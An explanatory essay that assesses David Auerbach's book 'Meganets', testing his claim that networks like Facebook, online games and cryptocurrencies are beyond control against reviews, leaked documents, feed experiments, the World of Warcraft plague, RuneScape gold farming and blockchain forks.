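# David Auerbach's "Meganets": the argument that networks of people and algorithms are beyond anyone's control

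## What a meganet is and why Auerbach says no one can steer it

"Meganet" is the American writer David Auerbach's word for a very large computer network together with the millions of people who constantly use it. Facebook is his usual example, but he also counts Google, Amazon, Bitcoin, the online game Fortnite, the chatbot ChatGPT and Aadhaar, the Indian government's identity-number system. He claims that nobody is in control of any of them, including users, regulators, and the companies, developer groups and agencies that run the networks (the operators, for short).

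Auerbach used to work for companies that operate meganets. In the late 1990s he went from Yale to Microsoft, where he worked on the Messenger chat service and added its smiley-face emoticons. He moved to Google in 2004. In The Free Press' *Why No One Can Control AI* (2023), he recalled that the AI behind Google products such as the search engine made faults harder to trace, and harder to fix without breaking something else. He left Google in 2008 and later became a columnist and author. PublicAffairs published his book *Meganets* on March 14, 2023.

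### The definition

The book defines a meganet as "a persistent, evolving, and opaque data network that controls how we see the world". According to a review by The Gospel Coalition, a Christian website, Auerbach calls the network persistent because it never goes offline or restarts from scratch, evolving because thousands or millions of users, programmers and AI systems keep modifying it, and opaque because people often can't work out why it behaved as it did. The verb "controls" is harder to defend than the adjectives, and Auerbach seems to have known this, since he changed it to "controls or at least influences" when talking to the technology news site IT World Canada.

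A meganet has three parts: the servers and users' devices, all running algorithms; the programmers and organizations that create and administer them; and the participants, who change the network by using it and whose behavior the network changes in turn. This mutual influence creates a feedback loop. For example, someone watches a cooking video to the end, so the recommendation algorithm offers more cooking videos. The viewer watches those too, which makes the algorithm even more likely to recommend cooking. Auerbach is worried about such loops operating among a few hundred million people, all of whose viewing also affects what the others see.

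Auerbach identifies a meganet by its volume, velocity and virality. Volume is the amount of data and the number of users. The book charts how many messages people send and how many photos they share each minute on various platforms, and Jacobs, in *Meaner than the metaverse*, a 2023 review for The New York Times, found the chart's precision unsettling. Velocity is the speed of interaction. In *Artificial intelligence out of control?* (2023), Auerbach told the podcaster John Koetsier that a recommendation algorithm may behave differently a second from now because it will have taken in new input from everybody else.

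Virality is the tendency of changes to set off more changes, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Auerbach and Koetsier compared two scares of the time. A quarrel over whether gas stoves harm health spread widely across the United States. The other scare was a rumor about the "15-minute city", a town with everything close to home, whose planners supposedly meant to forbid people to leave their districts. It spread much less, though Auerbach thought this was not "for lack of trying".

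### The argument, step by step

Auerbach starts by contrasting meganets with older software, which a company would write, ship and then repair as bugs turned up. The program didn't change while engineers were looking for a bug. Auerbach told Koetsier that between Windows 3.1 and Windows XP, engineers could fix the bugs one by one, and Windows did become more stable.

On a large network, every click, post and purchase is an input, so users alter the data and, through it, what the algorithms do. In his summary of the book, Auerbach calls this a "collective authorship" of the algorithms. As a result, he told Max Sklar in *Episode 282* of the podcast The Local Maximum (2023), every user gains a little control, though nothing decisive, and the people who build and administer the network lose some.

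That step is less secure than it looks, because users can gain influence without taking it from the operator. A supermarket's manager decides what goes on the shelves even though customers decide what sells. The operator of a social network likewise chooses which user actions its algorithm counts and how heavily it weighs them. But because users influence the results, the operator can't predict what the algorithm will produce tomorrow, even though it knows the rule.

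Meganets also change too fast for anyone to steer. In *What is the Meganet?*, Auerbach told the New Zealand journalist Paul Little (2023) that by the time Facebook has identified a problem and decided what to do, the problem has changed. Checking everything by hand would take more human labor than exists. Machine filters are fast enough but make too many mistakes, and they keep changing as people interact with them. So fixing faults one at a time, which worked for Windows, fails here because new faults keep appearing. The Gospel Coalition describes the expected trend, in which the systems grow more complex, their defects multiply, and people get worse at anticipating and fixing those defects, and perhaps at limiting the damage too.

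Auerbach therefore compares meganets to the weather, a chaotic system in which small differences now can make large differences later. People cope with the weather without expecting to control it. He also compares meganets to economies, where order arises from what millions of people do for their own reasons, with no guarantee that the order will be good. A network could become stable and still be unpleasant, and Auerbach told Koetsier that nobody wants a stable version of toxic online media.

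The comparisons to the weather and to an economy support different conclusions, though. Nobody owns the weather or can adjust it, but economies can be partly steered. A central bank can't set the price of bread in a given shop, but it can slow spending across a whole country by raising interest rates. Auerbach accepts as much when he tells Sklar that cryptocurrencies don't allow the degree of control that a central bank has over a national currency. If a meganet is like an economy, the question is what controls it has and who can use them.

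Auerbach told Sklar that operators fail to control their networks because of "incapacity", and that he didn't think the cause was a lack of will or even a financial incentive. Critics of technology companies, by contrast, tend to say that the companies could fix their networks but prefer the money. Auerbach's argument rests partly on motives. Misinformation about the pandemic brought Facebook criticism from all sides and no great profit, so presumably the company would have got rid of it if it could. He also takes blunt measures, such as Facebook's ban on political advertising around the 2020 election, as a sign that the finer tools don't work. He told Little that companies won't admit this because they would rather people think them evil than powerless.

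Both incapacity and greed can contribute to a network's failures. In her 2023 review of the book for The New Atlantis, *Digital Appeasement*, Bonnie Kristian points out that Facebook at times declined to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world", because demoting them reduced engagement. In those cases the company had a tool and chose not to use it. Whether a failure comes from inability or choice has to be settled case by case, even for problems on the same network.

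### Three kinds of control

A small calculation, which is not from the book, helps clarify what "control" means here. Suppose 1,000 people see a post, and each round of viewers brings in a new round *m* times as large, by sharing the post or by prompting the algorithm to show it to others. After *n* rounds, the latest round has 1,000 × *m*ⁿ viewers. Suppose one post has a multiplier of 0.9 and another has 1.1. The operator then changes a rule for everybody, such as by making sharing slower, and this cuts every multiplier by a fifth.

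| Viewers in the latest round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 0.9 | 900 | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| Multiplier 1.1 | 1,100 | 1,611 | 2,594 | 6,727 |
| 0.9 cut by a fifth (0.72) | 720 | 193 | 37 | 1 |
| 1.1 cut by a fifth (0.88) | 880 | 528 | 279 | 78 |

The two upper rows illustrate Auerbach's argument. After one round the posts are hardly distinguishable, with 900 viewers against 1,100, and an operator watching millions of posts would see differences like that everywhere. After twenty rounds the second post draws about 55 times as many viewers as the first. If a round takes ten minutes, that takes three hours and twenty minutes, quite possibly before any moderator has started a review.

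In the lower rows, the operator still doesn't know which post was going to spread but doesn't need to, because neither spreads under the new rule. Whether a post spreads depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 1, and a modest rule change can move it from one side to the other. In this example, whoever sets the multiplier has a good deal of power, although the Kirkus review of *Meganets* quotes Auerbach as writing that people look for where the power lies "when it does not lie anywhere".

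In a real network, the multiplier changes from one round to the next, users find ways around a limit, and an operator can't know beforehand that a new rule will cut sharing by exactly a fifth. Such a limit also holds back posts that everyone would have been glad to see.

Auerbach denies that anyone has fine-grained control, meaning the ability to decide, reliably and in time, what happens to each post, trade or record. He makes an exception for material that almost everybody agrees is intolerable, such as child pornography, where he told Sklar "you can get somewhere". Misinformation and toxicity are different because people disagree about what counts. Speed and size are therefore only part of the obstacle, since the dispute about standards would remain even if the network were small and slow.

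Auerbach grants that people can have aggregate control over meganets. This means they can change a network's overall behavior by changing its rules, without deciding individual cases. In his summary, he writes that people can "influence and tame" meganets by weakening feedback for all content alike, for instance by slowing whatever is spreading too fast.

In the 2023 conversation *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, Auerbach agreed that if everyone banned cryptocurrencies or closed Facebook, "you've killed the meganet", but added that governments lack the coordination and common will to do so. According to *The Digital Forces Commandeering Human Life*, a 2023 review in Law & Liberty, the book treats meganets as things that people can't simply turn off. But the difficulty varies a great deal between the systems on his list. The company that owns Facebook could switch off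 its own servers, while no single party could shut down Bitcoin.

Given these distinctions, Auerbach sometimes claims too much. He writes in his summary that centralized control "is no longer possible", and in the book that these systems have a will stronger than that of any single person, however powerful. His argument supports the narrower claim that operators can't manage a meganet item by item. Kristian objects to his description of Facebook's limit on forwarding messages as "constraining functionality artificially". She replies that a messaging app with unlimited forwarding is no more natural than one with a cap, since somebody chose the original setting too. On her view, Facebook may well be uncontrollable as a meganet, but the company doesn't have to run it as one.

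Auerbach's interviewer in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* suggested that a company could suppress a story by silencing influencers and ignoring ordinary users, an approach that falls between acting on a single post and setting a rule for everybody. On a social network, a few accounts have enormous followings and most have tiny ones. Removing accounts at random hardly affects such a network, but removing the largest can break it up, much as trouble at Chicago's O'Hare airport disrupts flights across North America. Auerbach answered that the network might re-form around the loss, and pointed to China, where plenty of dissent remains despite decades of effort and a large number of censors. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects total control, but it doesn't show that the censors have little control.

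The same interviewer asked whether people could stop worrying about Russian interference in elections, since a hostile government can't steer these networks if nobody can. Auerbach expected interference to continue, with effects so hard to measure that even the Russians would struggle to know whether it had worked. He does find some comfort in the general lack of control, and told IT World Canada that nobody having control is "better than somebody having it".

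### Whether meganets are new

Vast systems that no one directed existed long before Facebook. Kristian calls this the "I, Pencil" problem, after Leonard Read's 1958 essay about the many people in many places who help make a pencil, none of whom knows how to do the whole job. Worldwide markets have long worked without anyone directing them, and she doubts that Auerbach has shown how a meganet differs from them. She expects him to point to speed, and replies that new weapons regularly arrive before the defense against them, as the sword did before chain mail, and people catch up.

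In *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, one of several interviews he gave in 2023, Auerbach agreed that the economy was already a complex system. But he said a meganet needs algorithms as well as people, and the combination can be more explosive than an economy alone. A meganet also has to be big enough to affect a whole society, as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought high-frequency trading, in which firms' computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, probably qualified already. The scale has changed since then, now that a crowd of small investors can send a share price soaring without a large institution behind them, as with GameStop in 2021.

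This makes the difference one of degree, so Kristian is partly right. But degree can matter, because human review doesn't get faster when the network does. A pencil shortage develops over weeks, while suppliers look for more wood and buyers make do with pens, but a rumor can run its course in an afternoon. Auerbach speaks of complexity that "meets a certain bar" but doesn't say where the bar is, so a reader can't tell whether a new network meets it.

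The review in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* notes that the book leaves out the mathematics of complexity and chaos because it is for a general audience. It suggests that a brief introduction to the mathematics might have made it more convincing that independent agents can organize themselves beyond any one person's control. Without that introduction, the argument depends on the case studies.

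The three anecdotes that open the first chapter give the thesis little support. Iranian architects plan a skyscraper that is to be both a water park and a cryptocurrency mine, but never build it. Singapore's government promises to keep its Covid-tracing app out of law enforcement, then uses it for law enforcement. Estonia's president announces a technology supposedly based on blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, but it runs on simpler software. Kristian classes these as fantasy, deception and confusion. The Singapore story even counts against the thesis, since a government that puts its own app to a new use is controlling it.

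## Facebook and other social media feeds

Much of Auerbach's evidence about Facebook comes from the months around the 2020 US presidential election. He relies on a leaked memo and a few crude restrictions the company imposed at the time.

### The memo and the election measures

By Auerbach's account, Facebook executives drew up the memo in 2020, when critics were attacking the company over a glut of far-right material. Its action items included limiting two "memes": that Facebook is slow to spot misuse, and that it can't control its content. Auerbach concludes that these ideas worried the executives "because they were true". His summary of the book doesn't identify the memo's writer or the outlet that first reported it, so the wording rests on his account alone. The memo fits his claim that technology companies hate to look powerless. But even if he reports it accurately, it doesn't show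 that Facebook was powerless, because a company would want to stop such criticism whether or not it was fair.

The election measures are better evidence, though Auerbach describes them loosely. He writes that Facebook "banned all political advertising in the run-up to the 2020 election". In fact, Facebook announced on September 3, 2020 that it would refuse new political ads in the week before the vote, but campaigns could keep running ads they had already started. Facebook stopped all ads about politics, elections and social issues only after the polls closed on November 3, and it kept that ban in most of the country until March 2021.

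He also writes that Facebook limited the forwarding of links to five people at a time. That limit applied to Messenger, the company's private messaging service, where users could forward a message to no more than five people or groups at once. It did not affect the main feed, where anyone could still post a link for all their friends to see.

These corrections don't weaken Auerbach's argument much. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, justified the ban on new ads by saying that there might not be enough time to contest new claims in the last days of a campaign, which is close to Auerbach's point about speed.

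But the two measures he picked weren't typical. Mac and Frenkel (2021), in *Internal Alarm, Public Shrugs*, published part of an internal note about the days after the vote, when posts implying fraud made up around 10% of the political content that Americans viewed on Facebook. The company had launched about 15 measures before the election and added about 15 more in the days after it. Most made existing filters and penalties stricter, for instance by lowering the threshold at which the system acted. The note's author guessed that they had cut rule-breaking content by at least half, while also removing or demoting innocent posts and angering Republican users. This is an employee's guess rather than a measurement, but it is evidence against the idea that Facebook had no working tools.

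The best support for Auerbach comes from Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo that Nick Clegg, the company's policy chief, sent to staff in October 2021. Clegg called the emergency measures "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood. For example, Facebook had limited the spread of live videos that its systems predicted might concern the election, including some that did not. The company did lack fine-grained control, and it used aggregate control to hold back suspect material until human reviewers could look at it.

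### Inability or choice

Kristian replies in The New Atlantis that Facebook's difficulties follow from its own decisions. The company could show posts chronologically rather than let an algorithm rank them. It could go back to the version it ran in 2007, or wipe user data regularly instead of storing everything. Such changes might be hard to make, but she doesn't think they are like changing the tides.

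Her best example is Facebook's treatment of posts that users considered "bad for the world", which Roose, Isaac and Frenkel described in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (The New York Times, November 2020). Facebook had surveyed users about posts they had seen, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a machine-learning model to predict which posts would get that rating, then demoted them in the feed. Objectionable material became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material visible but didn't reduce visits, and the company adopted it.

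Kristian is a little unfair in saying that Facebook declined to demote such posts, because it did demote them, though weakly. But she is right on the main point, which is that the stronger setting worked and the company gave it up because of its effect on traffic.

The documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked in 2021 contain evidence for both sides. One piece of evidence for inability is an internal estimate, discussed in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, that Facebook removed less than 5% of the hate speech on its platform. In his memo to staff, Clegg cited a more reassuring figure, a hate speech "prevalence" of about 0.05%. The two figures are compatible because prevalence measures how much of what people view is hate speech, which can be a tiny share even if Facebook removes almost none of it.

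Facebook also struggled to contain Stop the Steal, the movement claiming that Donald Trump had really won in 2020. After the company closed the first Stop the Steal group on November 5, others replaced it, as in the game of whack-a-mole that Auerbach describes. Some of them were among the fastest-growing groups in Facebook's history. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) reported that organizers chose their words carefully to avoid enforcement, and in at least one case used posts that vanish after 24 hours. Facebook's analysts later concluded that by concentrating on individual violations they had missed the harm done by the network as a whole.

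Other documents describe failures that are harder to attribute to Facebook's inability to control its network. In July 2019, a Facebook researcher set up an account for Carol Smith, an imaginary conservative mother in North Carolina. Within a week, Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of pedophiles in the Democratic Party. Mac and Frenkel report that the company cracked down on QAnon groups in August 2020, thirteen months after the test began. That delay is too long to explain by the speed of the network, which can explain why nobody stopped a rumor in an afternoon.

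Facebook also gave up tools it had. According to Riley, it dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December 2020 and broke up a 300-person team that watched for election abuse, while the campaign to discredit the result was still growing. Former employees told Mac and Frenkel that Facebook relaxed the measures partly because it feared complaints from users. Clegg maintained that Facebook rolled them back only when its data showed a return to more normal conditions. Fortune (2021) reported that the company often abandoned fixes that conflicted with growth, and quoted Monika Bickert, a Facebook executive, denying that it had ever put engagement ahead of safety.

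In a presentation to Zuckerberg that TIME obtained, employees pointed out that Facebook already had a rule against "manufactured virality", the practice of recycling popular posts to build an audience, but didn't enforce it consistently. The company also had something like fine-grained control over the most prominent accounts. A researcher's memo from December 2020, quoted by CBS News, described senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, personally deciding whether a post broke the rules. Executives couldn't review billions of posts this way, but a handful of accounts with huge followings can matter more than millions of others.

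### Auerbach's remedies

Auerbach proposes damping measures, rules that weaken feedback for all content alike. A network could temporarily demote whatever is spreading too fast, give its loudest accounts less reach and quiet ones more, or add more variety and randomness to its recommendations. In *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, he called slowing things down the most feasible of these, though "only a partial fix". He told Koetsier that he didn't know whether Facebook's two election measures were good ones.

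WhatsApp, which Facebook's parent company also owns, has tried slowing the spread of messages on a very large scale. In 2018, after mobs in India killed people over rumors circulating on the app, WhatsApp limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, it limited users to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp reported a 70% drop in such messages within weeks.

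The company did this without reading any messages, because it encrypts them so that only the sender and recipients can see them. It had no fine-grained control over content but still changed how the network behaved. However, the 70% figure comes from the company itself and covers forwarded messages of every kind, including harmless jokes and useful health advice.

A limit can also be too weak to stop the most contagious material. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira, Garimella and colleagues (2019) simulated the spread of messages through public groups and found that forwarding limits could delay a message considerably but couldn't stop a highly viral one. Similarly, the cut of a fifth that stopped the post with a multiplier of 1.1 in the earlier calculation would only reduce a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.2, and that post would keep growing. Delaying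 a message may still help if somebody uses the time to check the claim.

Limiting the most active accounts looks promising where a few people do most of the spreading. In the internal report on Stop the Steal, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, Facebook's analysts calculated that 0.3% of the people inviting others to these groups had sent 30% of the invitations. A strict cap would have hindered those few, and almost no one else would have noticed it. Facebook has since begun to watch group invitations more closely, according to Mac and Frenkel.

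Auerbach wants feeds to show people a wider mixture of material, without rating it, to counter what he calls narrative bunkers, like-minded online groups in which nobody ever challenges the shared view of the world. He told Sklar that these groups form because feeds give people more of what they already seem to like. A company that instead showed people what it considers the truth would have to judge what is true, and he thinks warning labels mostly make people feel aggrieved.

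Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) tested something similar in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut content from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third in the feeds of a randomly chosen subset of some 23,000 users. These users saw more content from other sources and less uncivil language, but neither their political views nor their feelings about the other party measurably changed. Three months may be too short to get people out of a bunker, or friends, family and television may keep them there rather than the feed.

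### Changing feeds and changing minds

Two other experiments from the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics tested a feed without ranking and a feed without shared posts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users the chronological feed that Kristian recommends. The study included more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, and it also lasted three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed is clearly possible, then, but it doesn't improve content in every way. Users' political knowledge,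 polarization and other main attitudes stayed about the same.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from another group's Facebook feeds. This is a drastic damping measure, because resharing is how posts travel beyond their first audience. Users saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news afterwards, so the measure had removed useful information too. Again, their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

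These results provoked a dispute about the emergency measures, many of which Facebook was applying while the experiments ran. The comparison groups therefore weren't using the ordinary algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24% during the emergency period. If so, the experiments may have made the normal algorithm look more harmless than it is. The figure also bears on Auerbach's argument, because an operator that can cut untrustworthy news by about a quarter across a country has a good deal of aggregate control, even if it can't predict which posts will be affected.

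Later research on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues worked without the company's help, giving 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

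Two points is a small change, though a large one for ten days. The method also counts against Auerbach's preference for untargeted measures. He assumed that machines couldn't tell good content from bad accurately enough. But some mistakes that would be unacceptable in a filter that deletes posts or bans people are acceptable in one that only moves posts up or down.

X's own ranking had a less symmetrical effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump, but people who switched the other way didn't move back. Neither group changed its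 party allegiance or its feelings about the other party.

The researchers explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed conservative activists to users, and users followed some of them and kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. This may also help explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm changed so little, since the users in that experiment had already spent years with it. The result illustrates the feedback loop that worries Auerbach, because an operator can switch off an algorithm immediately, but part of its influence remains in the friends and accounts that users added while it was on.

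Operators can quickly make large changes to what people see, but the effects on people's opinions range from nothing measurable to modest shifts that remain after the operator reverses the change.

### What owners and courts can change

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Auerbach told Sklar the following spring that Musk had expected to "smash his fist" and get the network he wanted, and that this hadn't happened. But Musk could control the feed very precisely, at least for one account. In February 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that one of his posts about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than President Biden's. Musk had engineers work through the night, and they raised the ranking score of his posts by a factor of 1,000. He had less success with advertisers, who were free to leave, and in July 2023 he acknowledged that advertising revenue had fallen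 by about half.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed its rules just as abruptly. On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that it would replace its fact-checking program in the United States with notes written by users, limit its automatic filters mainly to illegal and severe material, and show people more political content again. For the first quarter of that year, Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. These are the company's own numbers, and it had loosened some of the rules that define a violation. Still, Meta seems to have got roughly the trade it wanted, with fewer wrongful removals and somewhat more abuse.

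Governments have since forced changes too. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by US states over features that the states said drove children and teenagers to compulsive use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide the number of likes from them and offer them a feed not personalized by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the terms last ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge approved the deal the same day.

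Nearly all of this is aggregate control. Shutting an app at midnight, for example, doesn't require anyone to judge individual posts. The exception is a requirement that Meta respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The twenty rounds of sharing in the earlier calculation took little more than half that time, so even if Meta meets this deadline, it may often respond after most of the damage is done.

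Auerbach thought governments were too disunited to shut Facebook down. Regulating it has proved easier, since 47 states with governments of both parties joined the settlement with Meta. But the states obtained its terms by bargaining. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that some observers doubt a law or court order imposing the same terms would have survived a constitutional challenge.

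It is too early to know whether the limits will help teenagers. Meta warns in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in having its competitors restricted too, but the states evidently took the problem seriously. The daily limit will drop to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, and about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting their own limits and paying matching sums.

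## Online games, cryptocurrencies and GameStop

Social media affect the outside world mainly by changing what people think and do, but networks that handle money can affect it more directly. Once real money enters a virtual world, Auerbach writes in a passage quoted by Law & Liberty, a meganet "gains a new sphere of influence to spread its chaos". If players can sell a game's gold for dollars, people who need dollars will play for a living, and a change to the game's rules can cut their income.

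Money also gives people a stronger reason to cheat. Sklar recalled that around 2017 he and his colleagues ran a game in which users won virtual coins, and everyone was telling them to turn the coins into a cryptocurrency. He is glad they didn't, because cheating was already a problem and would have become an industry.

### A plague in World of Warcraft

One of Auerbach's non-financial examples from games is a disease in World of Warcraft, Blizzard Entertainment's online fantasy game. On September 13, 2005, when the game had about 4 million players, Blizzard added an area called Zul'Gurub. The monster at the end of it infected players with Corrupted Blood, a disease that drained their health and spread to anyone standing nearby. The designers meant the disease to stay in Zul'Gurub, where only strong players went and it was little more than a nuisance.

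The disease got out of Zul'Gurub through players' pets. A player could dismiss a pet during a fight to keep it safe, then summon it again later. The game saved the pet's condition, including the disease, and nothing in the code removed the disease outside Zul'Gurub. In GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic*, Jeff Kaplan, the game's lead designer at the time, joked that the team had forgotten to check the setting that confined the disease there.

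Players went back to the crowded capital cities, summoned their pets and infected everyone around them. Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, estimated that each case in the cities could cause about 100 more in an hour. Weak characters died within seconds. The computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards were too tough to die, so they kept infecting passers-by. Players with healing powers rushed in to help, but reviving the dead gave the disease more characters to infect. Other players spread it on purpose for fun.

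Blizzard noticed almost immediately but needed days to work out the cause. In PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, its engineers said they could then either search every pet on every server or add some ugly code to check each pet whenever its owner summoned it. Meanwhile the company tried to quarantine infected players. That failed because the disease was so contagious, because Blizzard couldn't seal off part of the game properly, and probably because players resisted.

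Accounts of how the outbreak ended differ a little. Lofgren and Fefferman credit a server reset that removed the disease, while PC Gamer credits a rule change that made pets immune nearly a month after the outbreak began. GamesRadar+ mentions both the rule change and several resets. heise online's *20 years ago* points out that many sources mention a "hard reset" without explaining what it involved.

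The multiplier from the earlier calculation helps explain why the quarantine failed. With a multiplier of 100, a quarantine that blocked 98% of infections would still have left a multiplier of 2, and the plague would have kept growing. Blizzard ended the spread through pets by making them immune, which didn't require finding the infected ones. Auerbach is right that the company couldn't keep up case by case, but it did have aggregate control, which it was slow to use.

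According to Law & Liberty, Auerbach warns that the distance between Corrupted Blood and a global financial meltdown is smaller than people think. But Blizzard owned the servers and could restart them, even if that annoyed some players, whereas restarting a financial system would mean deciding who keeps the money.

### Farming for gold

World of Warcraft also had a currency, gold, which players earned through repetitive tasks. Some players preferred to buy gold with dollars, so new businesses, especially in China, hired workers to play all day and sold the gold they earned. A commonly cited 2008 estimate by the development researcher Richard Heeks put the number of these "gold farmers" at about 400,000. Auerbach told Sklar that gold farming anticipated cryptocurrency because it turned labor into a currency that people could exchange beyond regulators' reach.

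His more dramatic example is RuneScape, a similar game run by the British company Jagex. In 2017, as Venezuela's economy collapsed, Venezuelans began farming RuneScape gold because it held its value better than their own money. According to the review in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, the farming caused hyperinflation in the game that Jagex could not control, and some players called for the segregation of Venezuelans. Law & Liberty makes the broader claim that the farmers caused hyperinflation "in all the virtual economies".

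The farming and the hostility were real, but the hyperinflation is doubtful. Economists usually reserve the word for prices that rise by at least half every month, which multiplies them about 130 times in a year. Venezuela's currency reached that pace in late 2017, but neither review gives any price from RuneScape. The farmers were best known for killing green dragons and selling the hides and bones to other players. This moves existing gold between players and makes hides and bones cheaper, which is the opposite of inflation. Perhaps someone confused prices inside the game with the dollar price of its gold, which can fall simply because more people are selling it.

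Jagex had also shown years earlier that it could crack down on gold selling if it was willing to restrict ordinary players too. In January 2008, it banned very unequal trades, so sellers could no longer hand over a pile of gold for nothing. The rule also stopped players from giving their friends generous presents, and it was very unpopular. Jagex withdrew it in February 2011, after more than 1.2 million players voted and about nine in ten wanted free trade back. Later it began selling "bonds", which players can buy for real money and legally exchange for gold. In 2021 it put a 1% tax on most sales at the central market of Old School RuneScape, the version popular with the Venezuelans. The tax takes gold out of the game, much as a central bank drains money from an economy.

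### How people repair a blockchain

No company runs a cryptocurrency the way Jagex runs RuneScape. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the cryptocurrency's blockchain, a list of transactions grouped into blocks. In Bitcoin, some of these computers, called miners, race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and about every ten minutes a winner adds the next block. The other computers check the block and reject it if it breaks the rules. If they receive two valid versions of the list, they follow the one that took more puzzle-solving work to produce.

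That list forks, or splits, when some participants adopt new rules or a different transaction history and others don't. One version may overtake the other within minutes, or the two may permanently become separate currencies. A fork is the closest equivalent to Blizzard's reset, but nobody can order participants to adopt it.

On August 15, 2010, somebody exploited a bug in Bitcoin to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million ever to exist. The transaction contained two payments of 92 billion each, and their sum was too large for the software to store. It wrapped around to a tiny figure, like a car's odometer rolling over, and passed the software's check. Developers published a corrected version within about five hours. Miners who installed it built a new chain without the bad transaction, and by the next day this chain had overtaken the faulty one, 53 blocks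 after the exploit.

The fork of March 2013 was an accident. A new version of the Bitcoin software accepted an unusually large block that many computers running the old version rejected, so the two groups began keeping different lists. About 60% of the mining power was on the new version, but the developers still asked miners to go back to the old one, since many users couldn't follow the new chain. Two large mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) agreed, and the old chain overtook the new one after 24 blocks. In the meantime, one person had spent about $10,000 worth of bitcoins twice, apparently as an experiment. Law & Liberty describes the fork as the closest Bitcoin came to failing.

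In 2016, the community behind Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, faced a harder choice. The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum's blockchain, had raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17, a thief found that the program would pay out the same money repeatedly before updating its records, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Ethereum's own software had worked correctly. The DAO's rules froze the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. On July 20, most of the community adopted a fork that moved the money to an account from which investors could get refunds.

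Auerbach told Sklar that he remembered the split as about "90-10", which is close. In an informal vote counted by ether held, about 87% supported the fork, though only around 5% of all ether was represented, and roughly 85% of miners switched at once. The rest carried on with the old history as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the coins. Auerbach thinks the repair was ugly because it changed the basic ledger to fix a mistake in a program running on top of it. He accepts that people felt they had to do it, but says they can't do it regularly.

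He concludes that a currency can survive a fork "as long as most people come down on one side". He thinks the first Bitcoin repairs were almost unanimous because the community was small enough to follow its leaders. An even split between people who would gain and people who would lose would be far more dangerous. The 2013 case fits this account less neatly, because the majority of mining power had to give way and a couple of pool operators decided the outcome, which shows that a network with thousands of participants can still depend on a few of them in an emergency.

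### Larger communities, harder choices

In 2017, some Bitcoin miners and businesses wanted bigger blocks so that the network could handle more transactions. After a bitter dispute, they split off on August 1 and created Bitcoin Cash. Everybody who owned bitcoins at that moment received the same number of coins in the new currency. Bitcoin reached record prices within months, while Bitcoin Cash was always worth much less. The split shows that a serious disagreement can divide a cryptocurrency network without making it collapse.

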